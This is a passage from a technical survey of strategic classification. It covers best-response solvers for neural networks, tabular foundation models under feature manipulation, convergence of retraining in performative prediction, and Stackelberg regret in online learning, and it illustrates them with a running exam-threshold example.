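Levanon and Rosenfeld's 2021 method, which trains on predicted responses, needs a score that is linear in whatever people change. A neural network's hidden layers turn features x into a list of numbers φ(x), called a representation, and the final score is linear in those numbers. For neural networks, they therefore suggested assuming that people change the representation instead of the features. If people choose a new representation z' at cost c(φ(x), z'), the convex-concave procedure works as before.

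They consider this reasonable when the numbers in the representation correspond to real properties that people can change. Often the numbers don't, and a point in representation space may not match any possible applicant. Training also changes φ. If the network doubles all its representations, the distances between people double and the predicted manipulation affects fewer of them, even though what real applicants can do hasn't changed.

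Another version avoids these problems by letting people change only features that enter the score linearly, while the rest of the input can pass through any network. The recurrent network for bankruptcy prediction worked this way. It read up to 14 periods of a firm's history, but the firm could alter only its figures for the last one, which entered the final score linearly alongside a summary of the fixed history. Given at least two periods, the network nearly matched the accuracy possible without gaming. The experiment shows that a complex model can be protected when the part open to manipulation is simple, but it doesn't cover firms that could rewrite their whole history.

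### Searching for the cheapest accepted point

In *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) let people change their original features and respond to the whole network. Earlier work approximated this response by replacing the classifier's decision in the applicant's payoff with the network's raw score h. The applicant then maximises h(x') − c(x, x') by gradient ascent.

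In the exam example, suppose the score is h(x') = x' − 5 and the cost is ½(x' − x)², which keeps the manipulation radius at 2. The gradient response then raises everyone's mark by exactly 1. An applicant at 4.5 moves to 5.5, farther than she needs to. An applicant at 3.5 moves to 4.5 and is still rejected, although she could have reached 5 at a cost of 1.125, less than her gain of 2. The method therefore identifies only the applicants between 4 and 5, half of those who would actually manipulate. The predicted move also depends on the scale of the score function, so doubling the function doubles the move even though every mark gets the same decision as before.

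Geary and colleagues instead state the applicant's problem directly:

minimise c(x, z) subject to h(z) ≥ γ and c(x, z) < 2

Here z is the point she presents and γ is a small positive number that puts her safely on the accepted side. They turn the two conditions into penalties with adjustable weights λ and μ, neither of which may be negative. The result is a function called a Lagrangian:

c(x, z) − λ(h(z) − γ) + μ(c(x, z) − 2)

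The algorithm repeatedly adjusts z to lower this quantity and the weights λ and μ to raise it. While z is still rejected, λ grows and pulls z towards acceptance. If the cost exceeds 2, μ grows and pulls z back. At the end, the algorithm checks whether the person is accepted at a cost below 2. If not, it restores her original features.

The 2026 paper prints a plus sign before the acceptance term, which, with a non-negative weight, would penalise applicants for being accepted. The minus sign above appears in the earlier workshop version, *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*. The plus sign is probably just a misprint, since the method reproduced the exact responses to a linear classifier on an artificial data set.

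The algorithm is guaranteed to find the best response if the score is concave and the cost is convex, although Geary and colleagues say that both should be convex. With a convex score, the rejected region can lie between two accepted regions, and the search may settle on the farther one. Ordinary neural networks are neither convex nor concave, so the guarantee does not cover them.

An approximation is hard to judge without the true response. The final check helps because anyone who passes it has found a manipulation that works. The number of people a solver moves to acceptance is therefore a lower bound on the number who could gain acceptance, and the solver that finds more of them is closer to the true number.

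By this measure, the Lagrangian solver did better against all nine strategy-blind linear classifiers and eight of nine neural networks. On the Bank Customer Churn data, it got 12.8% of people past the network, compared with 0.4% for the gradient response. On Give Me Some Credit, a data set of loan applicants, the figures were 20.9% and 5.0%. The exception was the Employee data set, where the gradient response got 17.3% of people past the network and the Lagrangian solver got 15.6%.

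Geary and colleagues say they scaled the cost on each data set so that about half the people could game a linear classifier. Against the linear classifiers in this comparison, the Lagrangian solver found that between 0.3% and 38% could. If the scaling worked as described, the solver still missed many people. Geary and colleagues could have checked its results against the exact formula for linear classifiers, but they report no such comparison on these data.

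### Differentiating through the response

To train a network against these responses, the learner needs to know how the loss changes with the weights θ. If Δ is the point a person presents, the total derivative of her loss ℓ has two parts:

dℓ/dθ = ∂ℓ/∂θ + (∂ℓ/∂Δ)(∂Δ/∂θ)

The direct part of the gradient treats the presented features as fixed, while the indirect part accounts for how the person changes those features when the weights change. Repeated gradient descent, an older method, uses only the direct part.

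The implicit function theorem supplies the missing term ∂Δ/∂θ without tracing every step of the search. At a solution, z, λ and μ satisfy a set of equations, F(θ, z, λ, μ) = 0. If θ changes slightly, the solution must change by just enough to keep F at zero, so

∂(z, λ, μ)/∂θ = −(∂F/∂(z, λ, μ))⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ

The first block of the result is the change in z. Inverting the matrix would be slow, so Geary and colleagues approximate the inverse's effect with the first few terms of a series. They also stop the search for each response early to limit the computation needed for training.

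How this term helps the learner is less clear. On the exam, an applicant who moves to the threshold follows it when it shifts, so the indirect part cancels the direct part and the gradient is zero, as it was for linear classifiers. The same happens with any network, because everyone who moves stops where the score equals γ, and a loss that depends only on the score then does not change with the weights. With exact calculations, the total derivative is therefore zero for everyone who moves, and only people who stay put influence training.

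As a result, a qualified applicant who moves to the threshold no longer creates pressure to lower it, which is right because she gets in anyway. But an unqualified applicant who does the same no longer creates pressure to raise it, which is a problem because a high enough threshold would stop her. In practice, the shortened search and the truncated series make the cancellation incomplete, so experiments are needed to tell whether the method helps.

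### Results on nine data sets

Geary and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 units in four ways. In the tests, each person used any manipulation either solver had found that would get them a positive classification. The entries are strategic accuracies in per cent.

| Data set | Strategy-blind | Direct part, gradient response | Direct part, Lagrangian response | Total derivative |
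|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Customer Churn | 80.75 | 67.55 | 81.30 | 85.50 |
| Credit card default | 81.55 | 81.32 | 82.23 | 82.53 |
| Employee | 74.87 | 76.58 | 76.80 | 76.91 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.20 | 56.42 | 60.81 | 64.19 |
| Houses | 93.31 | 93.19 | 95.13 | 96.00 |
| HR Analytics | 78.84 | 80.25 | 78.71 | 78.21 |
| mobile c36 | 62.18 | 63.60 | 85.96 | 64.46 |
| Statlog | 71.00 | 68.00 | 69.50 | 71.00 |
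| Water Quality | 60.11 | 57.56 | 58.29 | 62.30 |

The total derivative did best on six data sets and tied with the strategy-blind network on Statlog. On HR Analytics it did slightly worse than the strategy-blind network. On mobile c36 the simpler method with the Lagrangian response beat it by 21.5 points, a difference that Geary and colleagues do not explain. Because of that one result, the simpler method has the highest average over the nine data sets, at 76.5%, compared with 75.7% for the total derivative and 73.8% for the strategy-blind networks.

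Many of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The paper describes its error bars as 95% intervals, but they match a single standard error. For example, the standard error for an accuracy of 71% on 200 test records is 3.2 points, exactly the figure printed for Statlog. With true 95% intervals, the total derivative has a clear advantage over the strategy-blind network on Bank Customer Churn, Give Me Some Credit, Houses and mobile c36. These intervals still account only for chance in the choice of test records, not for variation between training runs.

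A low number of successful manipulations may mean that the network is hard to game, or only that its surface is hard for the solvers to search and a more patient applicant could still get in. The workshop version, *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, shows how much the result can depend on the solver. On Give Me Some Credit, a network trained against gradient responses scored 50.2% against gradient responses and 50.1% against Lagrangian ones, so the training had given it no protection against either. A network trained against Lagrangian responses scored 62.6% against gradient responses but only 54.3% against Lagrangian ones. Testing it with the weaker solver alone would have overstated its accuracy by about 8 points. A solver stronger than both might also lower the figures in the table.

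Robustness also reduced accuracy on people who didn't manipulate. In the same experiment, the network trained against Lagrangian responses classified 62.5% of unmanipulated records correctly, compared with 73.6% for the strategy-blind one. Geary and colleagues acknowledge that such training can force people to manipulate when they would rather not. Their tests on the credit data let people alter every feature, whereas earlier work on the same data allowed changes to only some.

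### Models that predict from a table of examples

All of these methods fit a network to one data set, whereas developers of tabular foundation models train a large network once on an enormous number of artificial data sets, and users never retrain it. A bank gives the network a table of past borrowers and their outcomes, called the context, along with a new applicant's features, and the network returns a prediction in one pass. Replacing the table changes the predictions but not the weights.

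The best-known pretrained tabular model is TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) say in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* that its second version handles up to about 500 features and 10,000 rows of context. TabPFN's training data come from random causal models and random neural networks, neither of which simulates people responding to a classifier.

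Lv and colleagues therefore expected the model to do badly when people manipulate their features. In their tests, its accuracy fell and its wrongful acceptances rose as the proportion of manipulated cases grew. They also prove a lower bound on the error, but the bound contains a factor that shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. The proof therefore establishes a bias only for a context of limited size, and doesn't support their claim that some bias remains however much data the model receives.

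### Adding manipulated copies to the table

Their remedy, the Strategic Prior-data Fitted Network, changes the context and leaves the weights alone.

1. Choose some labelled examples from the original data.
2. For each one, use a response model to compute the features that this person would present to the deployed rule.
3. Put the original and the manipulated copy in the context as a pair, with the same label.
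4. Give the network this table along with each new case.

In their example, a person with features (0.2, 1.1, −0.3) and label 1 gets a copy with features (0.4, 1.0, −0.1) and the same label. The network can then use both versions when it classifies a new person.

The obvious alternative is fine-tuning, which updates the network's weights on the same manipulated copies. Lv and colleagues compared the two on spam data with simulated manipulation, in which spammers changed their tactics between one and five times. Fine-tuning needed another round of training and new manipulated examples after each change, so the time and data it required rose quickly. The context method only had to build a table of fixed size and run the network. They compared only the time and data required, and do not report which method classified more messages correctly.

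Djilani and colleagues do compare accuracy, though against attackers who seek any misclassification. Their defence gradually replaces rows of the context with altered ones. On loan application data, it raised the share of positive cases classified correctly under attack from 9.9% to 41.2% and did better than fine-tuning, but a conventional model trained to withstand attacks reached 81.5%. The attackers knew the weights and the context, so they were attacking the defended model itself.

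### The tests with 80% manipulation

In the main test of the Strategic Prior-data Fitted Network, 80% of the test cases had manipulated features and 20% had their original features. The entries are again accuracies in per cent.

| Data set | TabPFN, no manipulation | TabPFN, 80% manipulated | Best other baseline, 80% manipulated | Strategic network, 80% manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 91.00 | 85.05 | 85.90 | 89.80 |
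| Census | 87.20 | 81.05 | 81.80 | 86.72 |
| Credit | 80.54 | 74.83 | 75.40 | 80.32 |
| German | 79.20 | 73.05 | 75.39 | 77.71 |
| Spam | 94.12 | 92.45 | 93.71 | 93.71 |
| Diabetes | 81.22 | 76.93 | 78.62 | 82.41 |
| Synthetic | 91.50 | 85.05 | 86.10 | 90.20 |

The method led by 2.3 to 4.9 points on six data sets and tied with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, on Spam. On eight benchmarks without manipulation, it stayed within 0.3 points of TabPFN on a standard measure of ranking quality. Accuracy rose most as the number of examples in the context grew from 10 to about 50, and hardly improved after that.

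These comparisons favour the new method, though, because only it received manipulated examples. The appendix lists twelve baselines, including logistic regression, three methods based on decision trees and six tabular foundation models, and none trains against strategic behaviour. The results show that it helps to know how people manipulate, but not that a context table is the best way to use that knowledge. XGBoost trained on the same manipulated copies would have been a simple and informative comparison.

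The method also depends on the response model that generates the copies. Lv and colleagues tested this by keeping the test behaviour fixed and corrupting the model in three ways: adding random noise to the predicted features, leaving out some manipulated features, and replacing the Mahalanobis cost with a Euclidean one. Accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points, with the largest drop when features were left out. When they built the context from one type of manipulation and tested on others, the method still beat plain TabPFN every time.

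That is encouraging for a learner with a rough idea of the costs, but the tests covered a narrow range of behaviour. In one of the four types, the "noisy" response, people maximise the expected value of the score plus random noise. The noise averages zero, so it drops out of the formula, and the response as written is the same as the ordinary one. The tests also didn't include people who misunderstand the rule or aim for the wrong features.

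### Whose rule the applicants respond to

The most serious limitation is that nobody responds to the adapted predictor. The algorithm takes the manipulated test cases as input, and its response model is defined by the rule deployed before the context changed. The simulated people are in the same position as the spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 experiment.

In the exam example, suppose the college has published a threshold of 5, and everyone between 3 and 5 presents a 5. A context with manipulated copies would contain many unqualified applicants at exactly 5 and qualified ones just above it. A network that used this context well would reject a 5 and accept a 5.2, and it would be almost perfectly accurate on the current applicants. If the college then used this predictor openly, the next applicants would present 5.2. The accuracies in the table therefore measure how well the method corrects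 for manipulation that has already happened, not strategic accuracy in the sense of the Stackelberg game.

Even as a test of such correction, the setting is easy. Lv and colleagues let people maximise the raw score minus the cost, as in the gradient response, so people who are already accepted may raise their scores too. If everyone raised their exam mark by 1, a predictor could undo the manipulation by subtracting 1. But applicants who care only about being accepted stop at the boundary, where a predictor can't distinguish an original mark of 3.5 from one of 4.5, whatever examples it is given.

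## Retraining on manipulated data until the classifier settles

When applicants respond to a corrected classifier, the common practical remedy is to keep retraining it. The learner publishes a classifier, collects the data that people submit in response, trains a new classifier on those data, and repeats. This needs no cost function, since real applicants supply the responses. A learner with a response model can also simulate the loop, using predicted responses in place of real ones.

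The loop stops if it reaches a stable point, a classifier that is best for the data it induces. A stable point is not necessarily the Stackelberg solution, and the exam example shows how much the two can differ.

### From 5 to 6 in ten rounds

Suppose the college can publish thresholds in steps of 0.1 and keeps its current threshold when another would give the same error. After each round, it learns which applicants were qualified, including those it rejected. A real bank would seldom learn this about the applicants it rejected.

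Retraining starts at the strategy-blind threshold of 5, where everyone between 3 and 5 presents a 5. On these data, a threshold of 5.1 has an error of only 1%, because it rejects the whole cluster at 5 and wrongly rejects only the qualified applicants between 5 and 5.1. But once the college publishes 5.1, everyone between 3.1 and 5.1 presents a 5.1, and the error rises to 19%.

| Published threshold | Error after people respond | Error of the next threshold up, on the same data | College's decision |
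|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 20% | 1% | raise |
| 5.1 | 19% | 2% | raise |
| 5.5 | 15% | 6% | raise |
| 5.9 | 11% | 10% | raise |
| 6.0 | 10% | 11% | stay |

With each step, more of the people in the cluster are qualified. At a threshold of 6, half of them are, so the college no longer gains by rejecting the cluster, and it stops after ten rounds with an error of 10%. A threshold of 7 would make no errors, but the data collected at 6 suggest that it would misjudge 20% of applicants, the qualified ones between 5 and 7. Retraining treats the presented scores as fixed, so the college can't see that these applicants would raise their scores to 7 if that were the threshold.

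The final threshold also depends on the starting point. Every threshold from 6 to 7 is stable, so a college that started at 7 would stay there. One that started at 8 would drop to 5, which fits its data perfectly, and then climb to 6 like the others.

The rule for breaking ties also affects whether retraining settles. With the threshold at 6, nobody presents a score between 4 and 6, so every threshold in that range makes the same errors on the data. A learner that maximizes the margin would choose 5, the middle of the gap, and begin the climb again, repeating the same eleven thresholds forever with an average error of 15%. A learner that always took the lowest of the tied thresholds would go from 6 to 4, then to 5, and then climb back to 6, with an average error of about 16%. A finer grid only slows the climb. With steps of 0.01 and the original tie rule, the college needs a hundred rounds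 to reach 6.

### When the loop converges

The general theory comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data, and strategic classification is one case of this. Let θ be the classifier's weights and D(θ) the distribution of data that people produce in response. Repeated risk minimisation, their name for the retraining loop, sets

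θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θₜ)

A stable point θ_PS minimises the average loss on D(θ_PS). A performative optimum θ_PO minimises the average loss of θ on D(θ), where θ determines both the classifier and the data. In strategic classification, the performative optimum is the Stackelberg solution. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) match stable points with Nash equilibria in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, because at a stable point the learner's choice is optimal for the current data and people's choices are optimal for the current classifier.

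Perdomo and colleagues prove that the loop converges under three conditions:

- Sensitivity: the distance between D(θ) and D(θ') is at most ε‖θ − θ'‖. The distance here is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- Joint smoothness: the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights changes by at most β times any change in the weights or in the data.
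- Strong convexity: as a function of the weights, the loss curves upwards everywhere with a curvature of at least γ.

If the weights move by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the gradient by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature γ, its minimum then shifts by at most εβ/γ. So in every round

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖θₜ − θ_PS‖

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and the loop comes within δ of it after at most

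ln(‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖/δ) / (1 − εβ/γ)

rounds. Reducing the initial distance to a hundredth takes about 9 rounds if εβ/γ is 0.5 and about 46 if it is 0.9. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the limit to γ/((1 − α)β) when a share α of the data doesn't respond to the classifier. If half of all applicants never manipulate, the other half can be twice as responsive.

If any one of the three conditions is missing, the loop can fail. For example, take a single weight θ between −1 and 1, a loss of yθ, and people who respond with y = εθ. This loss has no curvature in θ. If θ is positive, y is positive too, so retraining sets θ to −1. The next round sets it to 1, and the weight keeps alternating between the two however small ε is.

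Repeated gradient descent takes only one gradient step on the latest data before deploying again, which is cheaper than training to the end. With step size η, which may be at most 2/(β + γ), it converges if

ε < γ / ((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ))

With very small steps, this limit approaches γ/(β + γ), which is slightly stricter than the limit for full retraining. When β is much greater than γ, the limit at the largest permitted step is about a quarter of that. Perdomo and colleagues don't know whether the stricter limit reflects a real difference or only their method of proof.

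These results assume that the learner has access to the whole distribution. For finite samples, the result from Perdomo and colleagues requires a number of records per round that grows as (1/(εδ))ᵐ, where m is the number of features plus one for the label. With ten features and εδ = 0.1, that is on the order of 10¹¹ records.

How good a stable point is depends on ε as well. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit by which a data point moves, every stable point and every optimum satisfy

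‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

Retraining is therefore nearly optimal when responses to the classifier are weak. A large penalty on the weights raises γ and so tightens the bound, but it also pushes the weights towards zero. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that such a penalty can remove the meaningful equilibria.

### Hard thresholds and smoothed responses

Best responses to a hard threshold violate the sensitivity condition because they can change abruptly. The applicant with a score of 4 presents a 6 when the threshold is 6, but goes back to presenting a 4 once the threshold passes 6. If 5% of applicants have exactly that score, raising the threshold from 6 to 6.01 shifts the average presented score by about 0.1. A much smaller rise would shift it just as far, so no finite ε satisfies the condition. Any finite set of records has such jumps, because each record makes up a nonzero share of the data.

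When scores are spread evenly, as in the exam, the jumps average out, and raising the threshold by h moves the distribution by at most 0.4h. But if the learner describes the threshold by a weight and a constant, as linear classifiers do, a small change in either can still move the threshold a lot. The rule 0.01x − 0.05 ≥ 0 accepts scores from 5 upwards, and 0.01x − 0.06 ≥ 0 accepts scores from 6 upwards, so changing the constant by 0.01 moves the threshold by a whole point. Smaller weights make the effect larger. The exam also fails the other two conditions, since a count of errors is neither smooth nor strongly convex. That is why it can have many stable points, whereas a problem that meets the theorem's conditions has only one.

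In their credit-scoring simulation, Perdomo and colleagues replaced the hard verdict with a smooth one. They used records of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted on a loan. The simulated people could change three of ten features: their use of credit lines, the number of lines they had open, and their number of real estate loans. Each person wanted the lowest possible score for default risk and paid ‖x' − x‖²/(2ε) to change features. The best response on those three features is

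x' = x − εθ

Everyone moves by the same amount in the same direction, including people the bank would have accepted anyway. Two classifiers whose weights differ by ‖θ − θ'‖ produce data that differ by at most ε‖θ − θ'‖, so the sensitivity condition holds by construction.

This is the same gradient response that missed half of the manipulators in the exam example. It makes the learner's task much easier, because a model with a freely adjustable constant could cancel a uniform shift in one round. The simulated bank was less free to adjust its constant, because its training objective penalised every weight.

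Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. With γ at about 0.054 and β at least 2, the theorem can guarantee convergence only for ε below 0.027, and 0.01 was the only tested value in that range. None of the tested values met the condition for repeated gradient descent, yet it converged for small ε, so the condition is stricter than necessary in this setting. In a version with two features, retraining settled close to the optimum when ε was small and oscillated when it was large. The simulation therefore supports retraining against mild, smooth responses, but it does not show how retraining would perform against applicants who stop at the threshold.

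### Games with a single equilibrium

The exam has a range of Nash equilibria, which is a problem if the two sides prepare for different ones. If applicants expect a threshold of 6 and the college applies 7, the college rejects every qualified applicant between 5 and 7, an error of 20%. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, therefore looked for conditions under which a game has exactly one equilibrium when the learner and the people who send the data move at the same time. Their theorem required convex losses that change in opposite directions as the score rises, plus a strictly convex penalty on each side.

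The proof was wrong. Brückner and colleagues report in 2012 that Kanzow, by then a co-author, had found the flaw. The argument split a matrix into two parts, showed that the eigenvalues of each part had positive real parts, and concluded that the same was true of the sum, which doesn't follow. In the corrected version, at least one equilibrium exists under mild technical conditions, but uniqueness requires more. Both sides' losses must have the same curvature, and the penalties must be strong enough. For logistic regression with equally weighted cases, it is sufficient that

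ρ_learner · ρ_sender ≥ 1

where ρ_learner multiplies the penalty on the classifier's weights and ρ_sender multiplies the senders' cost of changing their data. The cheaper manipulation is, the more the learner must restrain the weights. Perdomo and colleagues' limit of ε < γ/β has the same form, since 1/ρ_sender measures how easily people move, as ε does, and ρ_learner supplies the curvature γ.

Brückner and colleagues tested the condition on samples of 400 emails, running two algorithms from different random starting points. All runs reached the same solution when the condition held, and also when the product was only a quarter of the required value. With much weaker penalties, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria. But a learner would have trouble checking the condition in practice. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ_sender from the most recent training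 emails and could not, because its value hardly affected the filter's performance on those emails.

### Stronger responses and neural networks

When εβ/γ is greater than 1, better retraining methods may not help, because the stable point itself can be hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ slightly exceeds 1. This makes it as hard as computing Nash equilibria in general games, a problem widely believed to have no fast algorithm. The result holds even when the loss is squared and people's data shift linearly with the weights.

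There may be no stable point when responses are abrupt. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the learner predicts a number between 0 and 1 under squared loss. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. If the learner keeps retraining on the latest outcome, its prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both difficulties by letting the learner choose at random among several models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. A no-regret algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo prove that choosing uniformly among all the models such an algorithm has deployed gives an approximately stable mixture however people respond,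 even if a slight change in the model can change their responses abruptly. In the alternating example, if the learner retrains on all past outcomes instead of only the last one, its predictions settle around ½, which is also the optimum.

The result does not guarantee accuracy in general. A threshold of 6 on the exam is a stable mixture with only one member, but it misclassifies 10% of applicants.

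The 2020 theorem doesn't cover neural networks because their loss isn't convex in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids the need for that convexity by measuring how strongly the data respond to changes in the model's predictions. It tests repeated retraining on a version of the credit-scoring simulation. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) uses a similar simulation to study training on data from several past deployments. On average over 500 runs, longer histories reduced the oscillations but sometimes raised the loss along the way. After 50 rounds, all the variants had reached roughly the same stable point. That test simulated responses with random draws, so it gives little evidence about exact best responses.

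Geary and colleagues trained a network by repeated gradient descent against simulated responses. Their artificial data set was a ball of qualified points with unqualified points along one side. Most of the unqualified points could still get past the network. Training on the total gradient instead moved the boundary farther from them and kept more of them out.

### Who moves first when both sides keep adjusting

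The analysis so far assumes that people respond fully to each classifier before the next one appears. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption and argues that the relative speed of the two sides determines who leads. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the best response to it, so the filter's owner leads. If the owner retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers' success depends on the filter after it has been retrained on their new messages. They then do best to anticipate the retraining, which makes them the leaders. Ride-sharing drivers have done something similar by logging off together so that the pricing algorithm raises fares.

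The learner can sometimes gain by letting people move first. Suppose true scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome to be predicted equals the true score. The learner predicts θ times the presented score. People want high predictions, and each can add up to 2 points to their score. If everyone adds m points, the learner's best weight θ is 1/(1 + m²).

| | Points added | Weight θ | Learner's loss | Average rise in people's predictions |
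|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| People lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When people lead, they hold back because they know that the learner will discount inflated scores, and both sides do better. In this model the learner gains only if people can add more than 1 point. With a smaller limit, people add as much as they can whoever leads, and the order makes no difference.

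Two features of the example limit what an institution can conclude from it. First, the learner has no constant term. With one, it could subtract the common shift and predict perfectly in either order. Second, the model treats the population as a single player. A lone applicant's extra point barely changes the learner's weight, so each applicant would still want to add 2. The restraint therefore needs coordination, as among the drivers, or one large opponent such as a spam network.

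Zrnic and colleagues also prove that, in a version of logistic regression where only people with the negative label manipulate, neither side does worse when people lead. In simulations with 100 people and one feature, both sides clearly gained from this order when people could move 2 units and 10% or 50% of them had the positive label. The gain disappeared when people could move only 1 unit, or when 90% were positive. In the exam example, the college can't gain by following, because leading with a threshold of 7 already gives no errors.

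Fast adaptation can also backfire. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models populations of institutions and users who gradually copy successful strategies. When institutions adapted five times as fast relative to users, the share of starting conditions that left them with no protection against faking, their least preferred outcome, rose from 30% to 52%.

### From a stable point to the optimum

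A learner that waits for people to respond before retraining can still miss the Stackelberg solution. The college in the exam example waits every time and still stops at 6, because it evaluates each new threshold on data from the old one. To reach the Stackelberg solution, it has to evaluate each threshold on the data that threshold produces.

Finding the classifier with the lowest loss after people respond is harder than finding a stable point in the cases where retraining works. Perdomo and colleagues show that this loss can be concave in the weights even when the conditions for convergence hold, so gradient descent may end up at the edge of the permitted range and miss the best classifier. Hardt and colleagues had already proved that computing the global optimum is NP-hard for general cost functions. Anagnostides and colleagues show that it is PLS-hard to find even a local optimum, meaning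 a classifier that can't be improved by changing its decision on any single feature vector. PLS is a class of local search problems, some of which have no known fast algorithm.

A learner who knows how the data will shift can put that knowledge directly into the training objective. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) compares this method with training that ignores the shift, using simulated shifts, including some in credit data. The two were about equally accurate when the shifts were small, and the informed method did better as they grew. This comparison doesn't show how much the method would gain over repeated retraining.

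A learner without a response model can try small random changes to its classifier and compare the losses after people have responded. Zrnic and colleagues prove that if the learner updates slowly and this loss is convex, it will approach the Stackelberg solution. On the exam, the college with a cutoff of 6 could publish 6.1, even though its data predict an error of 11%. Once applicants had responded, it would find that the error had fallen to 9%, and it could keep raising the cutoff this way up to 7.

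## Learning how people manipulate from repeated deployments

From a threshold of 6, the college could reach 7 only by publishing thresholds that looked worse on the data it already had. Researchers in online learning, which deals with decisions made one case at a time, study how to run such trials without making too many mistakes. Their methods suit a learner who knows the general form of people's responses but not the details, such as how much effort anyone will put into manipulation.

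In each round, the learner publishes a classifier and a person responds to it. The learner then sees the features she presents and, in most versions of the problem, her correct label. Many of the theorems assume no fixed population and hold even if an opponent chooses each person to cause as many mistakes as possible.

### Two kinds of regret

The usual measure of an online learner is regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single classifier in hindsight. When people respond to the classifier, regret has two possible definitions. Let fₜ be the classifier published in round t, and xₜ the true features of the person who arrives.

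ordinary regret = Σ loss of fₜ on Δ(xₜ; fₜ) − min over f of Σ loss of f on Δ(xₜ; fₜ)

Stackelberg regret = Σ loss of fₜ on Δ(xₜ; fₜ) − min over f of Σ loss of f on Δ(xₜ; f)

Ordinary regret evaluates the rival classifier f on the features that people presented to the learner's own classifiers, whereas Stackelberg regret evaluates it on the features they would have presented to f. Dong and colleagues introduced Stackelberg regret to strategic classification after researchers on security games had used the same idea.

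A college that always publishes a threshold of 6 has no ordinary regret, since 6 is a stable point. But its Stackelberg regret grows by 0.1 per applicant, because a threshold of 7 would have made no errors.

Sometimes a learner can't keep both kinds of regret low. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) proves this with two linear classifiers, A and B, and four kinds of people who can each move by 0.1. The entries are error rates.

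| | People respond to A | People respond to B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by A | 20% | 90% |
| Judged by B | 5% | 25% |

B makes fewer errors than A on whatever features people have presented. A method that drives average ordinary regret to zero must therefore publish B almost always, which gives an error of 25%, while publishing A every time gives 20%. Repeated retraining would also switch from A to B and stay there. Because a standard online algorithm can guarantee low ordinary regret and still settle on the worse classifier, the methods below try to minimize Stackelberg regret instead. If some classifier in the class makes no errors after people respond to it, Stackelberg regret is the number of mistakes.

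### Learning from altered features alone

In the model of Dong and colleagues, the learner sees only labels and altered features, and each person may have a different, unknown cost function. Only unqualified people manipulate. Faced with weights w, each of them changes their features from x to the x' that maximises their score minus the cost of the change, w·x' − c(x, x').

The learner minimises a hinge or logistic loss, and the authors ask when this loss is convex in w even though people respond to w. They prove that it is enough for the cost to depend only on the change x' − x and to meet three conditions:

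- every actual change costs something;
- the cost is a convex function of the change;
- multiplying the change by k multiplies the cost by kʳ, for some fixed r above 1.

Half the squared distance satisfies all three conditions, with r equal to 2. A person then moves from x to x + w, and her score rises from w·x to w·x + ‖w‖², which is convex in w. The learner's loss on an unqualified person increases with her score, so it is convex too. The assumption that qualified people don't manipulate therefore makes the learner's problem easier. If they did manipulate, the loss on them would fall as ‖w‖² grew, and the argument would fail. The strategic hinge loss is non-convex for the same reason.

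Without the third condition, people may have no best response. Suppose an exam point costs an applicant 1 and the classifier gives it a weight of 1.1. Each extra point then brings her a net gain of 0.1, so she would keep adding points forever, whereas at a weight of 0.9 she wouldn't add any.

The learner still has to find the slope of a loss whose formula she doesn't know. When a person with label +1 arrives, the features are genuine and she can calculate the slope directly. When a manipulator arrives, she knows only the loss at the classifier she published. She therefore publishes w + δS instead of w, where S is a random direction of length 1 and δ is a small number, and uses

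(d/δ) · (observed loss) · S

as her estimate, where d is the number of features. On average this equals the slope of a slightly smoothed version of the loss. With one feature and δ = 0.1, suppose the loss would be 0.5 just above w and 0.4 just below it. The estimate is 5 or −4 with equal probability, and the average of 0.5 is the correct slope. A single estimate is mostly noise, so the learner needs many people.

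The Stackelberg regret over n people is at most on the order of √d · n^(3/4) when a fixed share of them manipulate, so halving the average regret takes 16 times as many people. With no manipulators, the regret is on the order of √n, and halving the average takes 4 times as many.

*The Strategic Perceptron* points out that responses are smooth in this model only because people want the highest possible score. The convexity result therefore doesn't cover applicants who care only about being accepted.

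### Cutting up the space of classifiers

Chen and colleagues' method can handle abrupt responses, and its learner simply counts classification errors. She doesn't know exactly what people maximise, but she knows the radius δ within which they can move.

Suppose a person presents features r. Her true features lie within δ of r, so anything else she could have presented lies within 2δ of r. A classifier whose boundary is farther away than that would have classified her the same way whatever she did. The learner sees her label, so it also knows whether that classification would have been correct. If δ is 2 and a college applicant presents a 5, the college knows how every threshold below 1 or above 9 would have classified her. It doesn't learn how the thresholds in between would have classified her, except for the one it published. If δ were 0.1, the uncertain range would run only from 4.8 to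 5.2.

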